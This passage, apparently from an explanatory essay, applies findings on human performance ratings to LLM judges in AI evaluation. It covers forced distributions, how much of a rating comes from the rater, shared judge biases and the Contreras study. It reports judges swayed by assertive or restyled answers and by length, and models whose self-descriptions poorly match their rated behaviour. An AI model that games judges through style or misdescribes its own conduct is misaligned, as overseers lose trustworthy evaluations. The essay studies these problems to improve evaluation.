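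The relative percentile method is a comparative format that also records the size of differences. A rater places each employee on a scale of 0 to 100, where 50 is average for the group. In a test with 170 managers at an assessment centre, which evaluates people through job exercises, these ratings provided information about the centre's results that absolute ratings did not. A developer could adapt the method by asking an LLM judge where an answer falls among a fixed set of reference answers, but the employee research doesn't show whether a model would do this well.

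Jelley (2016), in *Working With Social Comparisons in the Appraisal and Management of Performance*, criticises appraisal researchers for playing down how far performance is relative. They have practical reasons for this. An employee who learns that she came eighth out of ten doesn't learn what to improve, and she might have come first in a weaker team. People also dislike being ranked. Adler and colleagues cite an experiment by Iwan Barankay in which 75% of people said they wanted to know their rank, but most chose work without rankings when given the option.

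Ranking AI outputs such as lease summaries doesn't cause resentment, but the other two objections still apply. A developer who knows only that one model lost 60% of its comparisons doesn't know what to fix, and the result depends on which models it was compared with. The employee studies also can't show whether LLM judges should compare answers. They compared people on a whole period of work, where a misleading style is less likely to decide the result than in a short chatbot answer. With LLM judges, a more assertive tone can change many pairwise verdicts.

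Heneman also found that ratings combining several separate judgements agreed better with employees' results than single overall ratings did. In its tests, RAND found no such general advantage for LLM judges.

### Forced distributions

A forced distribution sets a quota for each rating. An employer might require every manager to put 20% of staff in the top group and 10% in the bottom one, and some employers dismiss the bottom group. General Electric made the practice famous under Jack Welch, and estimates from 2003 suggested that up to a quarter of the Fortune 500 used some version of it.

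In a study published in 2005, Steven Scullen, Paul Bergey and Lynda Aiman-Smith simulated 30 years of such dismissals. They varied the share of staff dismissed, the reliability of the ratings, the quality of hiring and the number of people who left voluntarily. According to a Newswise summary, the average potential of the workforce rose by as much as 48% when ratings were reliable and the employer dismissed the most people. The gains averaged about 16% a year for the first two years, then fell to 2% in year six, 1% in year ten and zero after year 20.

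A simple calculation shows why reliability matters. If quality is normally distributed and ratings are perfect, removing the bottom 10% raises the average of the rest by 0.195 standard deviations. With a reliability of 0.52, the gain is only

$$0.195 \times \sqrt{0.52} = 0.14$$

because the employer dismisses some good people and keeps some bad ones. Later rounds help less because the remaining employees are better and more alike. New hires are then less likely to improve on the people they replace, and the same amount of rating error hides more of the differences between employees. This part of the argument also applies to a developer who repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring answers from a set of training data.

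The simulation models who stays and who leaves, so its results don't show what happens to morale or cooperation when colleagues compete to avoid dismissal. A follow-up simulation, *A new hope for rank and yank*, gave poor performers a probation period before dismissing them. This may keep some of the gains and seem fairer to employees, which could reduce the number who leave.

Employers use quotas mainly because managers avoid giving low scores, a reason that doesn't apply to LLM judges. Quotas can also force serious errors in a safety evaluation. If a judge has to label 10 of 100 transcripts as dangerous and only 2 are, at least 8 of those labels are wrong. If 25 are dangerous, it must miss at least 15. A quota is safer when the true share is known, as it was for the conference papers, but a developer testing a new model rarely knows it.

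### How much of a rating comes from the rater

In 2000, Scullen, Michael Mount and Maynard Goff published an analysis of ratings for two large groups of managers, 2,350 in one and 2,142 in the other. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three dimensions, and the managers also rated themselves. The analysis estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from each source:

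| Source of variation | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| The individual rater's habits and impressions | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's actual performance | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

(Small effects of the rater's position in the organisation make up most of the rest.)

More than half of a rating therefore reflected who gave it. "Habits" here covers more than leniency, since a rater who likes one manager and is unimpressed by another adds to this share even if the rater's average score is normal. The finding is compatible with the agreement of 0.52 between supervisors, because that figure is for overall performance, whereas Scullen and colleagues analysed ratings of separate dimensions by people in different positions.

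*The moderating influence of job performance dimensions on convergence*, a meta-analysis of ratings by supervisors and peers, found that raters at the same level generally disagree about as much as raters at different levels. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences between individual raters, rather than from people at different levels seeing different sides of a manager.

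Personal quirks of this kind tend to cancel out when several people rate the same item. Let $\sigma_t^2$ be the variance due to true performance, $\sigma_s^2$ the variance of errors that all graders share, and $\sigma_u^2$ the variance of errors unique to each grader. For the average of $m$ graders, the share of variance that reflects performance is

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_u^2/m}$$

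Adding graders reduces only the last term. The table shows the correlation between the average rating and true performance, based on the first group's figure of 21% for performance. The middle column gives the correlation if the other 79% is unique to each grader, and the last column gives it if graders share half of that 79%.

| Number of graders | No shared errors | Half of the error shared |
|---|---|---|
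| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.59 |

When half of the error is shared, even an unlimited number of graders does no better than two independent ones. In general, if the graders' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ graders are worth

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent graders, a number that can never exceed $1/\rho$.

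Human raters share some errors too. A whole company may overvalue people who work late, and most readers may overrate fluent writing. The council's *Executive Summary* warns that consistency among raters can hide a systematic bias. So the middle column is too optimistic about people. LLM judges still have more reasons to share errors, because their developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods.

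### Biases that LLM judges share

Contreras's study has some of the most direct evidence on this. Contreras asked 25 models from 17 developers to describe their own behaviour by answering 300 questions, 30 times each. The answers formed five broad traits, including guardedness, verbosity and "responsiveness", which covers adapting to users and engaging with their requests. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. Three LLM judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the replies on the five traits, but none scored replies from its own developer's models. Human raters scored 300 of the replies.

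The human raters and the LLM judges agreed moderately well on how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51 over the five traits. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than most models, but people rated it slightly above average for guardedness.

For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings of the same behaviour. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but this was one of several tests and the p-value was not corrected for the others. The judges and the models they rated may therefore share an idea of what makes a good assistant that people don't hold.

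Noise in the human ratings could also lower the second correlation, and Contreras checked for this. Suppose that self-descriptions, judges and people all reflect a single underlying trait, each with some independent noise. The correlation between self-descriptions and people should then be at least as large as the product of the other two correlations, however noisy the human ratings are:

$$r_{\text{self, human}} \ge r_{\text{self, judge}} \times r_{\text{human, judge}}$$

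The left-hand side is 0.18, and the right-hand side is 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.32 when calculated from the unrounded figures. A bias shared by judges and models would produce a shortfall like this one of 0.14, but the 95% interval runs from a shortfall of 0.36 to an excess of 0.07. With only 25 models, chance could explain the shortfall, and Contreras calls the result "suggestive, not established". The link between the models' self-descriptions and the judges' assessments remained after allowing for the length and formatting of the replies.

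Contreras also reports that the judges' verbosity ratings followed word count much more closely than the human ratings did, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.44, and treats this as a known bias towards judging by length. Much of the gap may just be noise. The human verbosity ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for it gives

$$\frac{0.44}{\sqrt{0.31}} = 0.79$$

which is close to the judges' figure. People who read more replies might have turned out to rely on length almost as much.

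Tripathi and colleagues' test of restyled answers provides stronger evidence of shared bias. The restyling swayed all four judges, from two model families, about equally often. A panel of these judges would probably have changed many of the same verdicts.

Using judges from several companies should still reduce the effect of errors that the judges don't share, including a preference for their own company's models. But agreement among the judges doesn't prove that they are right. A developer can estimate how much error its judges share by subtracting human scores from each judge's scores and correlating the differences across judges.

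The human scores for this should be averages over several people, because any error in them appears in every judge's apparent error. If two judges make independent errors, each with a variance of 1, and the human score has an error variance of 0.5, the judges' apparent errors will correlate at 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

### Which findings carry over

For each finding about managers, the table lists the likely cause and whether that cause is also present in AI grading. "Supported" means that AI studies have had similar results, often in just one or two experiments.

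| Finding about managers | Likely cause | Present for paid annotators? | Present for LLM judges? | Direct AI evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating format has little effect | Differences between raters outweigh differences between scales | Yes | Partly; the wording and numbers affect the model directly | Common ranges gave similar results, but unusual ranges moved many scores and comparisons were easier to mislead | Does not transfer as a general rule |
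| "Rater errors" are poor guides to accuracy | Nobody knows how true quality is distributed | Yes | Yes | Bunched ratings ranked conference papers as well as spread-out ones | Supported |
| Teaching a shared standard improves accuracy | Raters have different standards | Yes | Yes | Scored examples helped GPT-5 at the top of the clock scale; Contreras did not vary annotators' training | Supported for LLM judges in one study; untested for annotators |
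| Comparisons are more valid than absolute ratings | People may find comparing easier, and comparing cancels leniency | Yes | Partly; a single judge's leniency is the same for every output | GPT-5 chose better answers by comparing, but weaker judges were easier to mislead | Supported for strong judges on ordinary answers; does not transfer to weak judges on misleading ones |
| Combined ratings beat one overall rating | Errors in separate judgements partly cancel | Yes | Partly; one judge's errors may be similar on every item | Separate items helped only weaker judges on one task | Does not transfer as a general rule |
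| Quotas prevent inflated ratings | Managers avoid low scores | Rarely | No | None for quotas when the true share is unknown | Untested |
| Averaging raters removes much of the error | Raters' quirks are mostly independent | Yes | Partly | Four judges were swayed by the same changes of style; Contreras found possible shared bias | Untested for annotators; does not transfer in full to LLM judges |
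| Self-ratings differ from other people's ratings | People tend to see their own work favourably | Not relevant | Uncertain; training may shape self-descriptions separately from behaviour | Self-descriptions barely matched human ratings in Contreras | Supported, probably with a different cause |
| Ratings rise when pay depends on them | Managers want to reward staff and avoid conflict | No; annotators have other motives | No | None | Does not transfer |
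| Supervisors rate from a general impression | They have to remember months of work | No; the output is in front of them | Mostly not, though very long transcripts may cause similar problems | None | Does not transfer for short outputs |

Several of these comparisons are only analogies. The statistical findings transfer best, because averaging doesn't remove errors that graders share, whether they are people or models. Findings about memory, resentment or office politics describe people in a workplace. A similar pattern in an LLM judge's scores may have a different cause and need a different remedy.

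The findings on managers' motives may apply more to the people who design an AI evaluation than to the graders. A manager whose reputation depends on the team has a reason to rate it highly, and a company that tests its own model before release has a similar reason. The company can get a better result without changing any individual score, by choosing the judge, the wording of the rubric and the cut-off. It would have less freedom to do this if it fixed these choices before seeing the results or let an outside group make them.
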